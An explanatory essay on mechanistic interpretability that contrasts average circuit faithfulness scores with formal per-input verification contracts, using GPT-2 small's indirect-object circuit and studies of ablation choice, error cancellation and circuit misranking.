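# Circuit faithfulness scores and verification contracts: from average agreement to guarantees for every input

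## What do a faithfulness score and a contract each claim?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal parts of a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. One of their main products is the circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they claim carries out one task, such as adding two numbers or choosing the name that completes a sentence. The usual evidence for such a claim is a faithfulness score. To compute it, researchers suppress the signals from everything outside the circuit, run what remains on a dataset, and measure how closely the results match the full network's, usually on average.

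Formal verification developed separately, in software and hardware engineering, and makes stricter claims. An engineer writes a contract for a component, which pairs a precondition on the inputs with a guarantee about the outputs, and then tries to prove that every input meeting the precondition gives an output meeting the guarantee. Even one rare exception makes the contract false. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applied verification tools to circuits in vision networks, so the same circuit can now have both a faithfulness score and a contract. A score of 99% does not establish a contract with a 1% tolerance, because the score is an average and a contract must hold for every input that meets its precondition.

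### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns it as the next token. Between input and output, attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, transform the information at a single position. Each component reads a running total and adds its output to that total, so every later component can read that output.

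Because of this arrangement, researchers can draw the whole model M as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge joins one component to a later one that takes its output as input. A circuit C is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and edges. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, so a node may be a whole layer, one attention head or a single neuron.

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and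 measured the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. The average was 3.56. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits.

The researchers then worked backwards from the output, replacing the signals along particular paths with signals from other sentences and measuring how much the logit difference changed. They identified 26 attention heads, which cover 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others use this to reduce later heads' attention to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers did not intervene on the MLPs, so their claim covers only the attention heads.

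### What stands in for the missing parts

A circuit can't be run on its own, because the heads inside it read a running total that the heads outside it also contribute to. To get the circuit's output C(x) on an input x, a researcher has to replace the outside signals with something else. This replacement is called ablation, or patching, and three versions are most common.

Zero ablation replaces each signal from outside the circuit with zeros. Wang and colleagues tried it and got noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average signal as a constant offset, so removing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the task.

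Mean ablation replaces each signal from outside the circuit with its average over a reference dataset. For IOI, Wang and colleagues built the reference sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging removes what varies between these sentences, such as which name stands where, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. The circuit therefore doesn't have to compute the shared information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that decide to output a name at all, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. The mean can also be a value that no real input produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based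 Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of activations that lie on the circumference of a circle, whose mean is at the centre.

Resample ablation avoids that problem. The researcher runs the full model on a second input and copies its activations into the places outside the circuit, so every inserted value is one the network actually computes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, pairs each test sentence with a fixed partner sentence for this purpose. The choice of partner affects the task. If the partner differs from the original by one randomly chosen name, the circuit has to favour the right name over a random one, which is a little different from naming the indirect object outright.

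C(x) thus stands for a circuit together with a chosen ablation, and Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation can change the score a great deal. A circuit that scores well under one ablation may still fail under a harder one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits by mean ablation and acknowledges that they are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a more demanding test based on resampling.

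### The score

Wang and colleagues averaged the circuit's logit difference over their sentences and compared it with the model's. The circuit fell short of 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, so they reported that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. Later work often uses a normalised version, which Mueller and colleagues write, in slightly different letters, as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of behaviour on the task, and Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference. m(C) is its value for the circuit with everything else ablated, m(M) for the full model, and m(∅) for the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. With m(∅) subtracted, f = 0 means the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model, and f = 1 means it has the same logit difference as the full model. Mueller and colleagues took the formula from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), where m(C)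 is explicitly an average over the dataset. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has the same ratio, with the averages written as expectations.

The IOI averages are m(M) = 3.56 for the full model and m(C) = 3.10 for the circuit. If the fully ablated model still had a logit difference of 0.20 (an invented figure), then f = (3.10 − 0.20) / (3.56 − 0.20) = 2.90 / 3.36, or about 0.86. With a baseline of 1.50, the same circuit would score 1.60 / 2.06, or about 0.78. The score also has no fixed upper or lower bound. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that f exceeds 1 when the circuit scores higher than the full model and drops below 0 when it scores lower than the baseline.

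The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the baseline is 0, the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 1, a perfect score. Dividing first gives 0.75 and 2, which average to 1.375. Wang and colleagues averaged first when they scored the IOI circuit, and Miller and colleagues found that its percentages are substantially higher if we divide first.

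*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead uses the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's. KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, rather than just the two in the logit difference, and equals zero when the distributions are identical. It is never negative, so an overshoot on one prompt cannot cancel an undershoot on another, though averaging over a large dataset can still dilute one very bad prompt. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them, and summarise the curve by the area under it or by the area between it and the line f = 1. The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which was built on their benchmark, ranked circuit-finding methods by the area under that curve. Sweeping over sizes avoids an arbitrary choice of circuit size,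 but each point on the curve is still a value of f.

### What a contract requires

A contract for a software function is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption, or precondition, and G is a guarantee. For example, a binary search function finds a value in a list by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot hold the value, and repeating. This works only if the list is sorted, so A is "the list is in ascending order". G is "the function returns a position that holds the value, or −1 if the value is absent".

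The function satisfies the contract when the implication A ⇒ G holds on every call. If the list is unsorted, the function can return anything without violating the contract, because an implication with a false premise is true. A single wrong answer on a sorted list violates the contract, however many correct answers the function has given.

In *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks*, Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) trace this style of specification to the pre- and postconditions of Floyd–Hoare logic, a system for proving programs correct. They trace the word "contract" to Bertrand Meyer's programming language Eiffel, and liken a contract to the datasheet of an electronic part. They define a component as the set of all behaviours it can show (for an ideal amplifier, all pairs of input x and output y with y = x). A property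 is also a set of behaviours, and a component has the property when all of the component's behaviours are in that set. The definition doesn't depend on how often each behaviour occurs, so it doesn't involve averages.

The function's caller also has a duty. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) defines an environment for a contract as any component that meets the assumption A, and an implementation as any component that meets the guarantee G when run with any such environment. This makes it easy to assign responsibility for a failure. If the caller passes an unsorted list and gets a wrong position, the caller is at fault.

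Contracts can be ordered by strength, and engineers call this ordering refinement. In the standard definition that *Pacti* (2023) sets out, one contract refines another if every implementation of the first also implements the second and every environment of the second is also an environment of the first. In practice, the stronger contract assumes less and guarantees more. For example, a contract for a search function that accepts lists in ascending or descending order and always returns the first matching position would refine the contract above. A programmer could swap such a function into any program that relied on the old contract. Two contracts can differ only in what G requires when A is false, which makes no difference, so theorists replace G with "G or not A" before comparing them. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) calls this step saturation and notes that it doesn't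 change which components satisfy the contract.

A contract can also cover a neural network. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) give one for a network in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and picks one of five advisories. The contract requires it to return "clear of conflict" for every input whose distance from the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) is at most 0.28, where inputs are rescaled and distance is the sum of the five absolute coordinate differences. This region contains infinitely many points, so testing could not cover them all, and they proved the claim with Reluplex, a neural network verifier. For inputs outside the proven regions, they propose a run-time monitor that would trigger a fail-safe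 action.

### The two claims in symbols

Let E stand for the average over inputs x drawn from a dataset D. A faithfulness claim about a circuit then has the form

(E[m(C, x)] − E[m(∅, x)]) / (E[m(M, x)] − E[m(∅, x)]) ≥ 0.86

and a contract claim about the same circuit has the form

for all x in A: |m(C, x) − m(M, x)| ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance, the largest gap between circuit and model that the contract allows. Hadad and colleagues use the second form for vision networks, with the whole output vector in place of the logit difference. Their A is a union of small balls around chosen inputs, so "every input" in their work means every input in those balls, which may be far less than every input to the task.

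A contract must also specify how signals outside the circuit are set. Under zero or mean ablation, these signals are constants, so C is a function of x alone. Under resample ablation, the output also depends on the partner input, so the contract must hold for every partner input it allows. Hadad and colleagues define this case separately, requiring agreement for every combination of outside activations that the network can produce from inputs in a given region.

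If the contract holds and A includes all of D, the circuit must also have a good faithfulness score. No single gap exceeds δ, so the average gap doesn't either, and dividing by |m(M) − m(∅)| gives |f − 1| ≤ δ / |m(M) − m(∅)|. With δ = 0.5 and the figures from the worked case, f must be within 0.15 of 1.

Close average agreement doesn't guarantee close agreement on every prompt. Suppose the circuit's logit difference is 3.10 on each of ten prompts, while the model's is 4.10 on nine of them and −1.30 on the tenth. The averages are 3.10 and 3.56, the figures Wang and colleagues reported for IOI. Yet on the tenth prompt the circuit picks Mary, the model picks John, and their logit differences are 4.4 apart. Miller and colleagues found that the actual IOI circuit is faithful on average but unfaithful on many individual examples.

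A contract for a set of inputs A is also a contract for every subset of A, by refinement. A circuit's faithfulness score, however, can be much lower on a subset than on the full dataset. If ten prompts all have the same full-model logit difference, and the circuit matches it exactly on nine and recovers none of it on the tenth, the circuit scores 0.9 on the dataset but 0 for a user who only sends prompts like the tenth.

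### Sampled or proven, average or every

A claim can be about an average or about each input, and the evidence for either can come from a sample of inputs or from a proof. All four combinations occur, though people tend to pair "tested" with "on average" and "proven" with "always".

| | Claim about the average | Claim about every input in A |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampled evidence** | The circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference on generated IOI sentences | A search through many inputs found none where the gap exceeds δ |
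| **Proven** | An exact or bounded average over a fully specified set of inputs | A verifier certifies that the gap stays within δ throughout A |

Most published circuits are in the upper left. Even there, the 87% is a plain calculation only for the sentences actually run. It becomes an estimate when someone extends it to all the sentences that the 15 templates could produce, or to indirect objects in English.

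A less familiar case is an average taken over every input in a finite list. Mueller and colleagues built their arithmetic task by enumerating the pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers, which gave about 75,000 questions. Running a circuit on all of them would give its average on that list with no sampling error, but the result would still be an average. If the researcher also recorded the largest gap, the same run could support a stronger claim, a bound that holds for every question on the list.

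In the upper right, sampling can refute a claim about every input but can never establish one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of the sentences that Wang and colleagues generated. That leaves roughly 700 failures in 100,000, any one of which refutes the claim that the model always gets IOI right. Even with no failures, the claim would have remained open for every combination of names and templates that the generator did not draw. This is why Păsăreanu and colleagues say that replacing a verification task with testing gives "only empirical guarantees". Sampling can support a weaker promise called a probabilistic contract, whose guarantee may fail with at most a stated probability under a stated distribution of inputs.

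### Carrying a property from the circuit to the model

The practical appeal of a contract on a circuit is that facts about the circuit become facts about the model. Suppose two statements hold for every x in A:

1. |m(C, x) − m(M, x)| ≤ δ
2. m(C, x) > δ

The first implies that m(M, x) is at least m(C, x) − δ, and the second implies that m(C, x) − δ is above zero. So the model's logit difference is positive on every input in A, meaning the model gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one.

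If δ = 0.5 and the circuit's logit difference on a prompt is 0.8, the model's lies between 0.3 and 1.3, so "Mary" is at least about 1.35 times as probable as "John". If the circuit's is 0.4, the model's lies between −0.1 and 0.9, and "John" might win. The guarantee therefore depends on the circuit's smallest margin across A, and an average of 3.10 cannot make up for one prompt at 0.4. In the ten-prompt example, δ would have to be at least 4.4 to cover the last prompt, which is well above the circuit's margin of 3.10.

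Hadad and colleagues bound the distance between the output vectors of the model and the circuit, which keeps each logit within δ of its counterpart. If the right answer's logit is δ lower in the model than in the circuit and the wrong answer's is δ higher, the logit difference is 2δ smaller in the model. To be safe under any of the usual distance measures, users of this kind of certificate should require the circuit's margin to be above 2δ.

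The argument also works in reverse for GPT-2 small on IOI. The model prefers the wrong name on about 700 sentences, so statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true on them, whatever the circuit or tolerance. No one can prove the transfer for the full set of IOI sentences, because its conclusion is false for those 700. A contract needs a narrower A that excludes them, and writing such an A in advance requires knowing what distinguishes them from the rest.

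Proving statement 1 requires reasoning about the full model, so one could instead try to prove directly that the model prefers the right answer. In Hadad and colleagues' method, the verifier even has to handle a network larger than the model, because it receives the model joined to a copy of the circuit. The advantage of proving statement 1 is that anyone can then check further properties of the same outputs on the circuit alone, provided that the margins are wide enough. For a single property, using the circuit is worthwhile only if it is so much simpler than the model that it also helps to prove statement 1.

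## What does a high faithfulness score leave open?

A faithfulness score depends on which inputs it averages over and what signals replace the network outside the circuit. A circuit can score near 1 and still fail badly on particular inputs or with other replacement signals.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is −1 on one and 7 on the other. With a baseline of 0, the score is

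f = ((−1 + 7) / 2) / ((3 + 3) / 2) = 3 / 3 = 1

which is perfect. Yet the circuit chooses the wrong name on half the prompts and is 4 away from the model on both. Taking the ratio for each prompt before averaging doesn't help here, since −1/3 and 7/3 also average to 1.

Errors can cancel in this way only if the circuit sometimes overshoots, as real circuits do. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which looks for the circuits that process temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports a score of 3.48 for one of them. A circuit can overshoot when it leaves out components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small, for example, has attention heads called Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

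Some circuit searches use the average score to decide when to stop. In *The Validation Gap* (2025), which studies how language models compute and check arithmetic, the search ranks edges by estimated importance, starts with the top 100, and adds 20 at a time until the average score is between 99% and 101%. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others passes this test if the errors cancel out in the average. Miller and colleagues raise the same concern about the IOI circuit. When they scored it prompt by prompt, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) reached 50%, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They argue that when scores vary this much, a good average may be partly the result of high scores offsetting low ones.

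The extreme scores probably make the circuit look worse than it is, because each one is a ratio. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000% of it, but the gap between them is only 0.99. If the model's is 10 and the circuit's is 5, the circuit recovers 50%, which looks less extreme, but the gap is 5. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues against normalised scores for single inputs for this reason. In one of its examples, the normalised error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 for a larger circuit. The paper warns against reading such a high value as a dramatic difference in behaviour, and measures the absolute gap between circuit and model instead. A contract's tolerance δ limits the same kind of gap.

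### How much a small average error allows

Researchers can rule out cancellation by averaging an error that is never negative, such as the absolute gap or the KL divergence. The average then limits how many inputs can have a large error. Call the average μ and the number of inputs n, and suppose that k of the inputs have an error of at least t. Those k inputs alone contribute at least k × t to the total error, and the total is n × μ. So k × t can't exceed n × μ, which means that

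k / n ≤ μ / t

By Markov's inequality, if the average error is 0.01, at most 2% of the inputs can have an error of 0.5 or more. Out of 1,280 inputs, that is at most 25.

The bound is very weak as a guarantee about every input. With t = 12.8, it still allows 0.01 / 12.8 of the inputs, or 1 in 1,280, to have an error of 12.8 or more. The average alone cannot give a tighter bound, because 1,279 errors of zero and one of 12.8 average exactly 0.01. If the error is a KL divergence and the model is certain of its next token, an error of 0.01 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of 99%, while an error of 12.8 means a probability of about 1 in 360,000.

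To rule out an error of t on any of n tested inputs, the average error has to be below t / n. With a tolerance of t = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.0004 for 1,280 inputs and 0.000005 for 100,000. The threshold falls as inputs are added, even if the circuit is no worse on the new ones. Recording the largest error is simpler, and the same run has already computed it.

The average constrains the error even less on inputs outside the dataset. Suppose the true average error over a whole distribution is 0.01, and one input in that distribution has a probability of one in a billion. Markov's inequality would allow an error of up to 10 million on that input.

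### Where the errors gather

The bad input in the Markov example could be any of the 1,280, but errors in real circuits tend to fall on a recognisable group of inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) separates the prompts a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and measures how often a circuit gives the model's answer in each group. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences. Under mean ablation, the 26-head IOI circuit has a normalised score of 0.956. It gives the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those the model gets wrong.

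Because the errors are so rare, the circuit's overall agreement with the model is still about 98.8%. IOI has only two candidate answers, so whenever the circuit disagrees with the model on one of these errors, the circuit gives the right name. The circuit is better at the task than the model it is meant to explain, and a researcher would learn little from it about why GPT-2 small fails on those sentences.

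Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time as long as the KL divergence from the full model barely rises. EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. In these experiments, all three were set to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, but under mean ablation their circuits reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of the IOI errors.

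Some evaluations exclude the inputs that the model gets wrong. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) favors a measure it calls hard faithfulness, which checks whether the circuit and the model predict the same token on each input, but its demonstration on GPT-2 small uses only prompts that the model completes correctly.

A circuit can match a model's wrong answers less often than its correct ones even when the search for it included many errors, so a shortage of errors may not explain the gap. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 (a 2-billion-parameter model from Google) got 430 of the 1,119 examples used for the search wrong. The resulting circuit, with 1% of the model's edges, matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers on new questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

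Small margins explain more of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors, because a model's errors are often close calls that a slight difference between circuit and model can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared the errors only with correct answers that had similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank. One circuit in Llama-3.1 matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those with similar margins, which is below its 54.9% on errors. For IOI, however, every circuit they tested still did worse on errors after this correction.

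At least part of the IOI shortfall comes from computation that the circuit omits. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add back, each at a particular token position, and made 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. It reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but lost agreement on 106 sentences that the model gets right.

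They then looked at how the added heads produce the wrong names. For each of the 137 errors, they replaced the signal that these heads read from the object being given, such as "bone", with the signal for "snack". The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of them. So the object in the sentence affects which name GPT-2 small chooses, an effect that isn't apparent from the original circuit or its score of 0.956.

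### The same circuit under different replacements

All the scores so far also depend on what stands in for the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how much this matters. They describe an ablation by six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace a component's whole output (a node), a single connection (an edge) or a complete path from input to output
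- what value to insert
- at which token positions to insert it
- whether to remove signals from a normal run or restore them in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied three choices about how to ablate. The original study had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing whole nodes with their means. Replacing a node changes what every later component reads from it, while replacing an edge changes what only one later component reads. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges, the scores were substantially higher. When they inserted activations from other sentences instead of means, the scores were lower, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating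 at every token position, rather than only at the ones the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the scores.

The test that best fits the original claim replaces edges and distinguishes between token positions, and its median score was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues note that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made the original researchers much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

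The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the means, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. Zhang and colleagues found that the same 26 heads score 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.644 under resampling, which takes the replacement values from another sentence, and 0.906 under optimal ablation. Optimal ablation uses constants trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. But the circuit reproduces 40.6% of the model's errors under resampling, where its score is lowest, compared with 15.2% under mean ablation and 10.0% under optimal ablation.

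Replacement signals can also carry information that pushes the circuit towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced every signal in the model with its mean, accuracy fell to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. When they instead resampled signals from a partner prompt, both the fully ablated model and the circuit had an accuracy of 0%, because the partner prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the inserted activations pointed to that sport. Miller and colleagues add that this result doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because those researchers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

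Even when researchers know exactly how a model works, which edges belong to the circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with small transformers whose weights were compiled from written programs rather than learned in training. One program reports, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge in this model carries only one thing the program uses, the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves them and the edge isn't needed, but zero ablation removes them and makes the edge essential.

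Earlier researchers scored three search methods that used resampling, but took the edges necessary under zero ablation as the correct answer. All three methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead took the edges necessary under resampling as the correct answer, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Ranking circuits of equal size

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so a score that depends on the replacement signals could lead them to choose the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components, so that size gave neither an advantage. They scored each circuit's faithfulness as the negative KL divergence from the full model, so higher is better. They also measured its behaviour with Q, the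 share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model. They call a pair misranked when the circuit with the lower Q has the higher faithfulness score.

The study covered 14 tasks. For four of them, earlier researchers had published circuits in ordinary trained language models: IOI, completing a Python docstring, forming an acronym, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" so that the second year is later. The other ten tasks come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose correct circuits are known. For each task, Geng and colleagues used 100 prompts for the faithfulness score and another 100 for Q. They always measured Q under resampling, with three partner prompts for each test prompt.

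They first made alternative circuits by hand, replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in a known circuit with the same number from outside it. This kept search methods out of the experiment, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. The swaps damaged the circuits. For IOI, Q fell from 99% for the published circuit to 87% on average when they swapped 10% of its edges, and to 48% when they swapped 75%.

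When the faithfulness score also used resampling, Geng and colleagues found misranked pairs in all 14 tasks, at rates of 4.4% to 7.8% for the four language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% for InterpBench. Other ablations often gave much higher rates. For Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, so the score favored the worse circuit more than half the time. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score had a Q about 25 percentage points lower on average.

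But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it and found that mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs, while zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

They then tested circuits from search methods. They ran ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP (an earlier, simpler version of EAP-IG) and Edge-SP (which, like Edge Pruning, learns which edges to keep) 30 times each on every task, and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. The table gives the share of pairs misranked on the four language-model tasks. The number in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs.

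| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Most of the losses under resampling are small, with a median of 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. In a task such as IOI, with 100 test prompts and three partners each, Q comes from about 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Some of these reversals could easily go the other way with a different set of test prompts. The losses under zero ablation are harder to dismiss, since 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points.

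KL divergence and agreement on answers also measure different things, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 51% and John 49%, and a circuit reverses the two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0008, but the answer changes. If the model gives Mary 99% and the circuit gives her 75%, the KL divergence is about 0.24, but the answer stays the same. Some misranking under resampling is therefore to be expected, even when both measurements use the same replacement signals.

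Geng and colleagues repeated the analysis with the logit difference and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. Misranking rates for the discovered circuits under resampling were 16.4% and 17.6%, similar to the 18.0% for KL divergence. The two difference scores increase with the circuit's margin for the right answer, even when it exceeds the model's margin.

The study's largest limitation is that Q is itself a score under ablation. When the faithfulness score uses zero ablation and Q uses resampling, a misranked pair shows that the two ablations rank the circuits differently, but not that the resampling ranking is correct. Geng and colleagues describe their result as a failure to match the model's behaviour under resampling, and say that a circuit could match the model's outputs without using the same mechanism.

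For Greater-Than, Q records whether the circuit's answer is a later year, not whether it agrees with the model's answer. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore combines a change of ablation with a comparison between two different goals. The difference in goals can't explain the whole rise, because the goals differed just as much when the rate was 4.4%.

Q is also an average. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gets about 0.9% of IOI sentences wrong. At that rate, it would make about one error on 100 test prompts, so a circuit could have a Q of 99% without reproducing any of the model's mistakes.

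### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues think the misrankings happen because ablation changes the inputs of the components that remain in the circuit, an effect they call context distortion. If they are right, undoing part of the ablation should correct the ranking. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits, all of which differed in Q by at least 0.5 points and were misranked on both sets of prompts. For each prompt, they saved the full model's signals. They then put some of these back where the circuit had replacements and recalculated the faithfulness scores.

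They tried ten random selections of signals at each of five sizes, from 80% down to 5% of the eligible groups of connections. A correction counted only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on the second set of prompts. They found at least one such selection for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, a 5% selection was enough, and it typically covered the inputs of a single component. A few signals from outside a circuit can therefore determine which of two circuits scores higher.

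The figure of 96 is weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks. Each pair had up to 50 attempts, and one success was enough. If a random restoration had a 6% chance of reversing a ranking on both sets of prompts, and the attempts were independent, about 95% of the pairs would have had a success. Restoration also makes the two circuits more alike, since putting back all the missing signals would turn both into the full model.

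Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls and didn't recalculate Q for the restored circuits. A useful control would run the same search on pairs the score had ranked correctly and count how many of those rankings it reverses. If that number were also high, the experiment would still show that rankings depend on the surroundings, but not that the original surroundings favour the better circuit.

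### What a contract has to state

The per-input tolerance δ in a contract should limit the absolute gap rather than a ratio, which can be enormous when the model is nearly undecided. The model's errors on IOI often have small margins, so a tolerance that is harmless on an easy sentence could allow a different answer on a difficult one.

To write the surroundings into the precondition, let z stand for all the signals that replace the network outside the circuit, and let Z be the set of values that the contract allows for them. The claim then becomes

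for all x in A and all z in Z: |m(C, x, z) − m(M, x)| ≤ δ

If the rest of the network supplies signals outside Z, the contract promises nothing.

Under zero or mean ablation, Z contains a single set of values, or one for each template. A contract with this Z is enough to carry a property from the circuit to the model, but it gives no reason to think the circuit would behave the same way if the values outside it changed. A researcher who claims that these components carry out the task and that the others don't matter needs a larger Z.

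Testing a few resampled partners gives little information about a large Z. If one partner prompt in 1,000 has a signal that makes the circuit choose the wrong name, a test with 100 prompts and three random partners for each would miss all such partners about 74% of the time. Hadad and colleagues avoid this by using a verifier to check all of Z at once.

Z can also be too small or too large to be useful. If Z contains only the signals that the full model produces on x, every circuit meets the contract with a gap of zero, even one with no components, because running the circuit with those signals reproduces the full model's output. If Z contains every possible value, probably no useful circuit could meet the contract, since a large enough signal from outside would outweigh what the circuit computes.

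One option in between is to let each signal take any value between the lowest and highest it reaches on a set of inputs. These ranges include the activations from every partner prompt in the set and their mean, but they may not include zero. They also allow combinations of values that no input produces, and a circuit could fail the contract because of one of these combinations.

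## How badly do published circuits fail on inputs from their own task?

Whether a contract holds depends on the largest gap between circuit and model, but most circuit studies report an average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, an early systematic study of the largest gaps, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran three published circuits on ordinary inputs from each circuit's own task and studied the inputs on which it did worst. The three were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small and a circuit that completes Python docstrings in a four-layer attention-only transformer. In the docstring task, the model sees a function and a partly written description of its parameters, and has to name the next parameter.

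### A million pairs of inputs

For each task, they sampled 1,000 clean inputs for the circuit to process and 1,000 corrupted inputs to supply the replacement signals. They ran the circuit on all one million pairs and recorded the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
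| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the means are high. If the model is certain of its next token, a KL divergence of 5.15 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.6%. The maxima could be higher on other inputs, because the researchers sampled at random and didn't search for bad cases. The million pairs contain only 1,000 different clean inputs, so the researchers treat the pairs as 1,000 independent samples when they calculate how reliable their percentiles are.

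They then listed the ten worst pairs for each circuit. The worst IOI pair has the clean sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and the corrupted sentence "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The model's top answer is "Tiffany" and the circuit's is "them". "Them" would be a sensible answer for the corrupted sentence, since Daniel could be giving the drink to both of the others, so the circuit seems to follow the signals from outside it. The circuit's top answer is "them" in eight of the ten worst IOI pairs.

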